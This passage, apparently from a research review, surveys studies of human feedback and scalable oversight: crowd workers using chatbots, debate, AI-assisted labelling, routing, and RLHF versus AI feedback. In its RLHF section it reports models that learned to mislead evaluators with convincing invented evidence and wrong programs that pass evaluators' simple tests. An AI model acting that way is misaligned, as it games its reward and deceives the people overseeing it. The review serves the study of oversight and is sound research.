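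Chua and colleagues trained no model, so their result concerns only the labels. They cite a 2026 study by Ali and colleagues, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values*, as evidence that such choices also affect the trained model. Ali and colleagues found that the demographic make-up of the pool, the handling of disagreement, the rating scale and the training method can change a model's behaviour.

### Whether a person gave the answer

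Annotators paid by the task can save effort by using a chatbot. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) a dollar per summary to condense medical abstracts (*Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). To identify AI-written summaries, they trained a classifier on ChatGPT's summaries and on ones that people had written before ChatGPT existed, and it was 99% accurate in tests. They estimated that 46% of the new summaries were AI-written if they counted any that the classifier scored above 50%, and 33% if they counted only those it scored at 98% or higher. Because there were only 46 summaries, the margins of error for the two estimates together run from 20% to 61%.

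A few weeks later, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* repeated the task on Prolific with a similar classifier. By 2025, researchers were relying more on behaviour than on writing style. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* looked for participants who pasted text or typed far fewer characters than their answers contained, then checked each case by hand. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 and flagged those who copied questions and pasted in outside text, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted using AI.

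| Study | Platform and date | Task | Evidence | Estimated AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | MTurk, June 2023 | Summarising an abstract | Classifier | 33–46% of 46 summaries |
| *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* | Prolific, mid-2023 | Summarising an abstract | Classifier | 33–35% of 161 workers |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | Prolific, May–July 2025 | Three behavioural studies | Keystrokes | About 9% of 928 people |
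| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, July–August 2025 | Survey | Pasting and admissions | 8% of 50 people |
| Xu and Malkin | MTurk, July–August 2025 | Survey | Pasting and admissions | 83.7% of 49 people |

The lower figures for Prolific in 2025 may reflect differences in the tasks, detection methods and measures against AI use, so they don't show that its workers had become less likely to use AI. Summarising a medical abstract is hard for a person and easy for a chatbot, while giving an opinion about drones takes little effort. A classifier can mislabel text because of its writer's style. Keystroke records miss anyone who retypes a chatbot's answer, and they don't show whether pasted text came from a chatbot or another person. The keystroke study also had measures to deter AI use, which can reduce it substantially. In a 2023 experiment with 720 workers, asking them directly not to use AI and showing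 the abstract as an image cut estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%.

The gap between the platforms is more convincing, because Xu and Malkin used the same survey and the same signs of AI use on both. Someone clicking at random might falsely admit to using AI, but excluding people flagged only by their own admission would still leave the MTurk figure at about 80%. However, the MTurk participants may not all have been separate people, since 41% had closely related internet addresses. The Prolific figure comes from only 50 people, so it is compatible with an actual rate anywhere from 3% to 19%.

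Researchers' own impressions are less reliable. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of these, 44 had noticed AI-written answers, most often because of their style or because the worker finished unusually fast. But the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Asking workers whether they used AI doesn't work well either. In the 2023 prevention experiment, only 11 of the 31 workers with the clearest signs of AI use admitted it.

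Preventing AI use doesn't guarantee good answers. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on MTurk, 29% of participants gave irrelevant answers or replied to open questions with just "yes" or "no". AI-written answers can look better. In the 2023 Prolific studies, summaries that the classifier labelled as AI-written kept more of the abstracts' key terms than human ones, but were more similar to each other.

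All of these studies measured written answers, so they apply most directly to demonstrations, rubrics and written reasons. An annotator who asks a chatbot which of two replies is better only has to click on one, so a keystroke record may contain no sign of it. Agreement rates wouldn't reveal much either. Suppose that any two independent judges agree 73% of the time, a chatbot agrees with people equally often, and 30% of annotators start copying its choices. Both members of a pair will be copying 9% of the time, so the agreement rate rises only to 75%, which would look like a slight improvement to anyone checking the data.

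### Causes and effects

An annotator may prefer a reply that contains a factual error because they were in a hurry, liked its style or copied a chatbot. Telling these causes apart requires an experiment.

The effect on a trained model is equally hard to infer from the data. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and found that standard ones favoured one reply about as strongly when annotators were divided as when they agreed, even if training included every individual vote. Their alternative, which predicts a range of scores, was better at distinguishing pairs on which annotators were divided from pairs on which they agreed. To learn whether the choice of reward model changes a chatbot's behaviour, a developer would have to train a chatbot with each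 one and compare them.

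## Experiments on how well people judge AI output, with and without AI help

In a controlled experiment, researchers choose outputs whose quality they already know, vary the conditions under which people judge them, and count the correct judgments. Most of the experiments below test some form of scalable oversight, which means methods meant to let people supervise work they couldn't judge well or quickly enough on their own. The help usually comes from another AI system, which can also be wrong.

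### Unaided judgement before and after RLHF

In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues pointed out that people miss errors in model-written summaries, and tested whether model-written critiques help them find more. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes errors harder to catch.

The study used two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a Python program. Thirty-five freelancers with experience of close reading had three minutes to judge each answer, with access to the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts. For each task, they judged outputs from before and after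 RLHF on 250 questions, without knowing which were which.

RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but evaluators approved their outputs more often:

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
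| Questions, reward model trained on votes from the public site Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

The evaluators tried at least as hard when judging the trained model. They used the full three minutes on answers from both versions, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, so the result wasn't caused by a few gullible people. The trained model's arguments were self-contradictory less often, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read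 and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

The reward partly explains why the model's incorrect programs misled people. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. This trained the model to pass the kind of check that evaluators usually made. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people far less often.

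The time limit also matters. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words, so finishing one in time would have meant reading about 1,200 words a minute, which is too fast to read carefully. The evaluators therefore had to rely heavily on the argument, as a hurried annotator would.

### A dispute over the training set-up

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll object that the question-answering model had little chance to learn to answer correctly. The training code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. By GPT-4o's estimate, this left 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward model didn't see the story, so it could judge arguments only by how they sounded. When the researchers reran the training, the question-answering model gave the same letter, either A or B,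 about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the Chatbot Arena version of the experiment by supplying full stories, switching to a newer model that could read them, and having it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas with the original model it had stayed at about 50%. When they used the newer model with the shortened stories, accuracy hardly improved, but it no longer fell as the reward rose.

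The original team defends both choices in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an earlier version of the critique. They write that truncation is common in popular training software, and that a reward model without the passage imitates people who have no time to check a long source. But the original paper mentions neither choice and presents its set-up as standard practice.

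The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces this effect, but it doesn't affect the human measurements. Even with the passage available, people approved far more wrong answers from a model that had been rewarded for sounding convincing. This is close to the situation in the theory of partial observation, where the annotator doesn't see everything. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so nobody has measured how convincing the repaired model's remaining errors are. They also reran only one of the three settings. For programs, they found milder faults, such as about a third of the problem descriptions being cut short, and they would be somewhat surprised if these explained most of the effect.

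### Critics, conversations and deference

Another model can point out errors that people miss. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of code. Its critiques improved human reviewers' results. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

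Sandwiching, an earlier design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, tests for this. The researcher picks a task on which a model is more capable than the participants but less capable than the experts who hold the answer key. Participants then try to get good answers from the model without asking an expert. Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran such a test in 2022, letting participants chat with a language model about exam questions and long reading passages. Participants using the model scored higher than either participants or the model alone.

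That looks like successful supervision, but a much simpler strategy could produce it. Suppose someone knows the answer to 30% of the questions and accepts the model's answer to the rest, and the model is right 75% of the time on any kind of question. The pair scores

$$0.30+0.70\times0.75=82.5\%,$$

which beats the model, although the person hasn't checked a single one of its claims.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed Bowman's data and found signs of this strategy. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were significantly less likely to answer correctly. This fits poorly with the idea that careful cross-examination produced the gain, though it doesn't prove that conversation was useless, since people probably talk longer about harder questions. The strategy also stops working as models improve, because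 it depends on people knowing things that the model doesn't. It explains less about the results on the reading passages, where people and model may have had different skills.

Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments on combining people and AI. On average, the combinations did worse than the better of the two partners working alone. They tended to do better than either partner alone when the people were better than the AI.

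### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides which is right. Researchers hope that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one, so that a judge who couldn't find the answer alone can still recognise the better case. Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that is correct half the time.

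The first results with human judges were mixed. Two experiments by Alicia Parrish and colleagues in 2022 found that one or two rounds of debate didn't help people answer hard reading questions. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) and Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Khan's team also found that more capable consultants got judges to agree with them more often, which made the judges less accurate. Jain and colleagues read this literature as showing that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't, for instance because only they can read the passage.

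In two newer experiments, judges begin with opinions on the subject. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used factual claims about COVID-19, on which many people hold firm beliefs. Judges' accuracy rose by 6.9 percentage points after a debate and fell by 1.3 points after a consultancy. Human judges reached 70.1% accuracy with debate, while language models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

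*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a larger improvement, from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). Those percentages match 38 and 53 correct answers out of 92, which would make it a small test. If each question had two possible answers, guessing again at random would have raised accuracy to about 50%, so debate may account for only part of the rise. The paper also reports that the benefit carries over to related topics, where accuracy went from 50.6% to 58.4%, but its test gives a p-value of 1.0, which is no evidence of transfer. Results with AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance.

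How well debate appears to work depends on the baseline it is compared with. When consultants are assigned an answer to defend, a judge who always agrees scores 50%, so any method that discourages blind agreement looks good by comparison. In open consultancy, as in ordinary use, the model defends its own answer, which is often right, so a judge who always agrees may score 75% or 90%. As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model.

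### Judges who already know the AI's answer

Recchia and colleagues ran two such comparisons. The two-choice questions covered surgery and other areas of medicine, contract law, the law of evidence, and translation into Lojban, an artificial language. Few participants knew much about any of these subjects. The AI's answers were right 75% of the time, and the researchers told participants that it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time".

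In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions before and after talking to a chatbot. Half of them first read two arguments by the chatbot, one for each answer, as in a single round of debate. Telling half of the participants about a possible £6 bonus made no detectable difference.

Participants' accuracy rose from about 56% to about 70% after the conversation, but stayed below the chatbot's 75%. Participants who had read both arguments reached 73%, compared with 69% for those who hadn't, and the planned test found no significant benefit from the arguments. In an unplanned analysis, however, people who had read both arguments did better on questions the chatbot got wrong, and they moved less towards its answers overall.

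Each participant had one question on which the chatbot's initial answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 still answered it correctly. In 20 of these cases, the chatbot switched to the correct answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant caught it contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues doubt that catching contradictions would work on a model that is consistently wrong or competently deceptive. It would have failed against the more consistent arguments that Wen and colleagues' model learned to write.

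The second study gave people better conditions. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in Britain each answered 48 questions and earned $17.50 per question. For each one, they stated an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of the freelancers also got a list of AI-written questions to help them check GPT-4's claims.

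The guided group scored 73% and the other group 74%, a difference that chance could explain. Accepting all of GPT-4's answers without checking them would have scored 75%. Neither group did better than that, although the participants did roughly 1,700 hours of research in total, at 20 minutes a question.

The guidance may have been poor, since experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead a layperson in a useful direction. Among the first 67 participants, the guided group did slightly but significantly worse (72% against 74%). The gap disappeared among the remaining 39, who had clearer instructions and could earn $15 for each correct answer.

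Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. Someone who finds that three of the AI's side claims are correct may trust its conclusion more, even though the fourth contains the mistake.

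This explanation is plausible, but misleading web pages could also raise confidence in a wrong answer, whatever the person believed at the start. To separate these explanations, some participants would have to research the same questions without seeing the AI's answer. Ten people did so and also averaged 73%, but the researchers hadn't assigned them at random, and their scores varied widely. Two got 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people with AI help, and two got 50% and 58%.

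### Checking labels that an AI has suggested

Many developers save time by having a model label the data first and asking annotators to correct the labels. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied this arrangement with 2,784 people in the United States. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, each with a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and had to say whether the sentence was correct. The researchers had written the sentences themselves, so they controlled the errors. They randomly varied whether people who rejected a value had to enter the correct one, whether the first three sentences were all correct or all wrong, and whether the most accurate tenth of participants would get a bonus of 75 pence.

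Only the first of these had a clear effect. People who had to supply a correction rejected fewer suggestions, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct values. Their overall accuracy on this set of tables was slightly higher (68% against 66%), though the difference vanished after adjustment for who the participants were and how long they took.

Attitudes mattered more. Some participants had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, and those with a less favourable view of it caught more errors and were more accurate. The mix of tables helped them, however. Of the seven that counted towards the score, four carried a wrong suggestion, so rejecting everything would have scored 57% and accepting everything 43%. Suppose a sceptic catches ten points more of the wrong suggestions than other people do, and wrongly rejects five points more of the correct ones. On these seven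 tables the sceptic gains

$$\tfrac47\times10-\tfrac37\times5=3.6\text{ points}.$$

Reviewers with the same habits would lose 3.5 points if the AI were right nine times out of ten. Sceptical reviewers are valuable where errors are common or where a missed error does more harm than a false alarm.

People also notice some kinds of AI mistakes more often than others. Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of values from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the labelling rules. Beck and colleagues included no group that worked without suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better alone.

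*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) compared people working with and without AI help on a task with no single right answer. In the published version, 350 people made about 7,000 annotations, marking which themes appeared in excerpts from community conversations. The main set had 200 excerpts about COVID-19 and vaccines and 20 possible labels, and five people read each excerpt. Some worked alone. Others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama, shown as text, as text with a note that they came from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

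Annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt when working alone and 66 to 91 seconds with the suggestions, partly because those with suggestions also answered a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators with suggestions felt more confident and believed they understood the task better. They failed the attention checks just as often as the others.

Without help, a majority of annotators chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested, compared with 81% to 87% when they could see its suggestions. The number of excerpts labeled "basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19, which would change what a health department concluded about why people got vaccinated.

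Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against both sets of labels using the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels from unaided annotators and 0.79 against the labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's own labels were the same both times, so its score rose only because the annotators' labels were closer to them. Agreement between annotators also rose, which a developer who used agreement to check quality would have taken for an improvement. All five annotators endorsed 38% of GPT-4's choices when those choices were already highlighted, compared with 8% when nobody saw any suggestions.

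Because the task is partly interpretive, the assisted labels aren't necessarily worse. The suggestions may have helped people notice themes they had overlooked. But the resulting data no longer measure independent human judgement, which is usually the reason for hiring people.

Reviewers' opinion of a system can also change while the system stays the same. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, had 107 people check a face detector that was right on 80% of images throughout. Participants' estimates of its accuracy fell between the first round and the third. Those who had to redraw wrong boxes were more inclined to think the detector had deteriorated than those who only marked them as wrong. The abstract reports that giving such feedback also lowered trust, but in this experiment the two groups' trust ratings didn't differ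 significantly. In another experiment, where participants could adjust which words a system treated as important when sorting texts by subject, they thought the system was improving even though its accuracy hadn't changed.

### Sending each case to the better judge

Instead of having a person review everything, a developer can split the work. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tried this on 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models, each of which careful raters had already marked as accurate or inaccurate. The AI rater searched the web, collected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. The most common verdict became its answer, and the share of valid attempts that agreed with it became its confidence $c$. The routing rule was

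$$\text{final verdict}=\begin{cases}\text{the AI's verdict} & \text{if } c>0.62,\\ \text{the majority of human raters} & \text{if } c\le 0.62.\end{cases}$$

Working without help, 475 people recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. The AI was right 87.7% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Giving those sentences, 15% of the total, to the human majority raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain of 1.6 points is the majority's 10.8-point advantage on those sentences multiplied by their 15% share.

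The rule works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy and people make different mistakes from the AI. Both conditions held here. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it should, though a range of other thresholds also helped.

They next tested whether AI help would improve people's verdicts on the sentences that the AI found difficult. One group worked alone and nine others each saw a different selection from the AI's work, with about 72 people per group. Splitting the sentences by whether the AI's own verdict was right separates useful help from mere influence:

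| What raters saw | Effect when the AI was right | Effect when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | Better (71.3% to 79.3%) | No clear change (61.5% to 64.0%) |
| The AI's overall verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| Overall verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts, with or without confidence | Better (84% to 86%) | Worse |
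| Two opposing cases, as in a debate | No clear change | No clear change |

Only the search results with quotations significantly raised accuracy overall, from 69.3% to 73.3%. The full explanation had the largest effect, helping people when it was right and hurting them when it was wrong. Opposing arguments protected people from being misled but didn't help them learn anything, perhaps because they had to read twice as much text or because the model had not been trained to argue both sides.

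### When help improves judgement and when it replaces it

Let $q$ be the share of cases in which the AI is right, $g$ the rise in people's accuracy on those cases when they get its help, and $l$ the fall on the others. The overall change is

$$q\,g-(1-q)\,l.$$

On Jain and colleagues' difficult sentences, $q$ was about 0.6 and the full explanation gave a $g$ of 13 to 15 points. A loss of around 20 points on the sentences the AI got wrong is enough to cancel that gain. If the AI were right 90% of the time, the loss would have to be nine times the gain to cancel it, so the same explanation would look very helpful.

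People who judge more accurately with AI help might still add nothing to the AI's own accuracy. If they score 75% alone and follow a 90% accurate AI in almost every case, they will score close to 90%, but the developer could have had the same accuracy without them. An experiment that compares assisted people only with unassisted ones can't detect this. It also needs the AI's own score for comparison and a separate count of the cases in which the AI was wrong.

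By that standard, the quotations improved people's judgement, while most of the other help partly replaced it. Jain and colleagues' raters still had to draw the conclusion themselves, and a quotation can be useful even if the AI misread it. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, people could look up as much evidence as they liked, but they had already seen a conclusion. When people see the AI's conclusion may matter as much as what help they get. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which having people decide before seeing the AI's advice reduced their reliance on it.

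But help without a conclusion isn't always enough. Search results alone had no measurable effect, and people given Recchia and colleagues' list of questions to research did no better than people without it. The AI has to do some part of the job well, such as finding the relevant passage, and leave a part that the person can do.

With routing, no person checks the verdicts that the AI is confident about. The AI was right on about 92% of the sentences it kept, so roughly 125 of these verdicts were wrong. Better help for the raters can't correct these mistakes. They made up about three quarters of all remaining errors in the best version of the system, which combined routing with quotations and reached 91.3%.

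### Practice, pay and missing answer keys

Practice may explain a good part of the two-point gain that seemed to come from the quotations and produced the 91.3% figure. To collect enough verdicts for a majority vote, Jain and colleagues reopened the quotation condition to people who had taken part before, 264 in all, many of whom had practised by then. They compared this group with the unassisted raters from the first round. When they tested the pool again later, unassisted individuals were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%, and routing with their unaided votes reached 90.3%. In that last round the quotations no longer helped, and adding the AI's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence made people significantly worse at judging.

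Most experiments are far shorter than a professional annotator's work, which may last months. Beck and colleagues' participants judged ten tables, and those in Recchia and colleagues' first study answered four questions. Over months of similar work, an annotator may get better at it, get bored, or learn which shortcuts nobody checks, and short tests can't predict which of these will dominate. They also provide little evidence about motivation. A 75-pence bonus that nine people in ten won't receive is a weak incentive, so its failure doesn't show that pay is unimportant. Even in the better-paid study, at least one freelancer passed the work on to somebody else, since the rules let freelancers name a substitute.

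Measuring accuracy requires an answer key, so all the accuracy figures come from questions that experts, or readers with unlimited time, could already answer. Scalable oversight is meant for work that even they can't judge. Researchers can imitate this by asking laypeople about surgery or limiting them to three minutes, but a layperson's difficulty with surgery may not resemble a surgeon's difficulty with an operation that nobody has tried. Jain and colleagues expect reliable answer keys to become harder to obtain as models improve.

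Of the AI systems in these studies, only those that Wen and colleagues trained had learned from the people judging them. Beck and colleagues planted their errors by hand. In training, the same kind of reviewer judges a model thousands of times, and the model can adapt to whatever the reviewers miss. Most of these experiments also did not use the verdicts to train a model. Only a comparison of training runs can show whether two more correct verdicts in a hundred produce a noticeably better model, or whether a developer could do as well with AI judgements alone.

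## Training runs that compare human feedback with AI feedback

RLHF needs people at one step, to judge which of two outputs is better. With AI feedback, a model makes that judgement and the rest of the training stays the same. Researchers can therefore train one system on human judgements and a similar one on AI judgements, then ask people which system's answers they prefer.

The judging model gets the user's message, both outputs and a written instruction, such as a principle or a list of criteria, and has to answer "1" or "2". The developer usually records the probability $p$ that the model gives to "1", not just its answer. The reward model then learns from the penalty

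$$\ell=-p\log\hat p-(1-p)\log(1-\hat p),$$

where $\hat p$ is the Bradley–Terry probability, worked out from the reward model's own scores, that output 1 wins. A person's click corresponds to a $p$ of 0 or 1, which gives the usual penalty. An AI judge can also mark a close call as 0.55.

### Constitutional AI

At Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained a chatbot to be harmless without using any human labels of harm. Their method has two stages:

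1. A chatbot trained only to be helpful answers prompts that are meant to provoke harmful replies. It criticises its own reply according to a written principle and rewrites it. After four rounds, each with a randomly drawn principle, the developers train a new model on the rewritten replies.
2. The new model writes two replies to each prompt, and a separate model picks the better one according to one of 16 principles. A reward model learns from these choices, and the chatbot trains against it as in RLHF.

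Large models' rewrites were almost as harmless without the self-criticism. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated.

People still supplied much of the data. The reward model was trained on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness as well as 182,831 AI comparisons of harmlessness. People also wrote the principles, the worked examples for the judge and 42,496 of the provocative prompts.

The judge was more accurate on test questions when it reasoned before answering, but it usually named a winner at the end of its reasoning, so the recorded probabilities were close to 0% or 100%. Chatbots trained on these labels gave more extreme replies. Bai and colleagues therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. When the judge is 99% sure, this limit reduces the target score gap between two replies under Bradley–Terry from 4.6 to 0.4.

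Crowdworkers then compared the chatbots in conversation. The paper reports the results as Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. At a given level of helpfulness, the chatbots trained with AI feedback were more harmless than those trained with human feedback, and they almost never dodged a question.

The comparison wasn't entirely fair to human feedback. The earlier workers had chosen the more harmless reply, which often meant rewarding a refusal to discuss the subject, while workers in the final test had instructions to prefer replies that explained their objections. The human-feedback chatbot had therefore trained for a different goal than the test measured, and it also started reinforcement learning from a different model than the AI-feedback chatbot did. The result is good evidence that a developer can change a written principle more easily than tens of thousands of old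 labels, but weaker evidence that the AI was a better judge of harm.

### The same pairs with human or AI labels

At Google, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) made a closer comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained reward models on the same pairs of outputs, with either the original human labels or labels from a large PaLM 2 model. They then used each reward model to train a much smaller PaLM 2 model, and human raters ranked the trained models' outputs. The baseline model had no training on preferences.

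| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, adjusted for length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback beats baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human feedback beats baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI feedback beats human feedback | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

Raters had no significant preference between the outputs of models trained on AI feedback and those of models trained on human feedback. Adjusting for length removed more than half of the apparent improvement in summaries for both kinds of feedback.

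On a third task, raters judged 88% of replies harmless from the model trained with AI feedback, 76% from the model trained with human feedback and 64% from the baseline. They judged each reply separately and only for harm, so a chatbot that refused every request would have scored 100%.

The AI labels matched human choices on summaries 78% of the time. Lee and colleagues compare this with an agreement rate of 73% to 77% between people. The comparison favors the AI because the test included only pairs on which the human annotator was highly confident. Without that filter, the AI labels matched human choices at most 69% of the time for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness.

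The reward models trained on AI labels were also worse at predicting people's choices on new pairs of summaries (74.2% against 79.3% for those trained on human labels), yet training with them led to equally popular summaries. A reward model trained on human labels may gain some of its accuracy by learning the habits of particular annotators, which wouldn't make the summaries better for anyone else.

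AI feedback was much cheaper. The paper estimates that an AI judgement costs 6 cents at GPT-4's 2023 price, which covers reading each pair twice, once in each order, and writing a short explanation each time. It estimates that a human judgement costs 67 cents, since Google's labelling service charges about 11 cents per 50 words and a comparison averages 304 words. Labelling all 92,000 comparisons in the summary dataset would therefore cost about $5,500 with AI and $62,000 with people. Neither figure includes the cost of setting up the AI or training the annotators.

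Even a weak judge was useful. The smallest PaLM 2 model matched human choices on summaries only 63% of the time, and on 56% of pairs it chose the same position after the researchers swapped the two summaries. Raters still preferred summaries from the model trained on its judgements to the baseline's 68% of the time, or 59% after the length adjustment. Averaging the two orders probably helped. If the judge tends to choose the second summary, $p$ rises in one order and falls in the other. The average is then near 50%, which has little effect on the reward model instead of training it on a false preference.

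The researchers also tried using the small model's scores directly, without a reward model. The small model rated each output from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. On helpful dialogue, the judge and the chatbot began as the same model, and raters preferred the trained version to the original 66% of the time.

### Which comparisons to send to people

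Adding AI labels to human ones doesn't necessarily help. When Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both, the resulting summaries beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone. Chance could explain the difference.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, instead send people the comparisons that an AI has probably got wrong. Their method works as follows:

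1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on the labels.
2. For each pair, the developer subtracts the reward model's score for the rejected reply from its score for the reply that GPT-4o chose.
3. A large positive difference means that the label fits the general pattern, so it stays. A large negative difference means that it strongly contradicts the pattern, so the method reverses the label without asking anyone. People label the pairs just above that cut-off.
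4. The reward model retrains on the trusted AI labels and the human ones, with each human label counted several times. Then the process repeats.

Human answers help most on pairs where the AI's label is more likely wrong than right. On pairs in the middle of the range, GPT-4o is right slightly more than half the time, so a human answer is less likely to correct a mistake.

On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, human labels for 6% of pairs raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. Labelling the same number of randomly chosen pairs produced about a sixteenth of the gain. The human labels all fell within one quarter of the dataset and covered 24% of the pairs there. GPT-4o's error rate was 25%, so people could have corrected most of its mistakes in that quarter. The resulting reward model then labelled the rest of the data.

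The human labels had almost no effect unless Xu and colleagues also repeated them and removed the doubtful AI labels. Accuracy reached 87.7% with both steps, but without them five rounds raised it only from 75.0% to 75.8%.

At 2023 prices, labelling 100 comparisons costs $67 with people and $6 with AI. Labelling all 100 with AI and having people label six of them as well costs about $10. But a developer still has to find and train the annotators, even if they label only a few comparisons.

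The final reward models' reported accuracies, 91.8% on Anthropic's dataset and 89.6% on OpenAI's summaries, are suspiciously high. When annotators disagree, a model can do no better than predict the more popular reply in each pair, which limits how often it can match individual choices. The reported agreement rates were 63% for Anthropic's dataset and about 73% for OpenAI's, and the formula that converts agreement into accuracy gives limits of 75% and 84%. The test labels were therefore probably much more consistent than ordinary human choices, perhaps because of filtering, and the method may save less work on messier data.

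The method can also miss consistent biases in the AI labels. If GPT-4o always favours longer replies, the reward model will learn that preference too. The affected labels will then look trustworthy, so people won't normally review them. As a safeguard, people check a few of the trusted labels, less than 0.1% of the data. This check would reveal a serious misunderstanding of the task, but could easily miss a bias that affects only some subjects.

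In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) look for a reward model's weak spots by testing it on pairs that people have already checked. If the model gets a pair wrong, the method finds up to eight similar unlabelled pairs for AI judges to label. If the model gives the right answer a probability $p$ above one half, the method finds $8(1-p)$ similar pairs, rounded up, so a pair answered correctly with 90% confidence leads to only one more. The AI judges also see similar human-checked pairs as examples. The method can detect a bias that all the AI judges share if the human-checked pairs include cases where that bias matters.

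Filtering new training data with AI judges alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Adding the human-checked examples improved AI labelling by 0.9 points. In these tests, "human" meant a person with considerable help. A separate experiment started from a score of 71.0 and varied what annotators could use:

| What annotators had | Gain in score |
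|---|---|
| The conversation and two replies | 0.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on what to look for | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and other tools | 3.2 |

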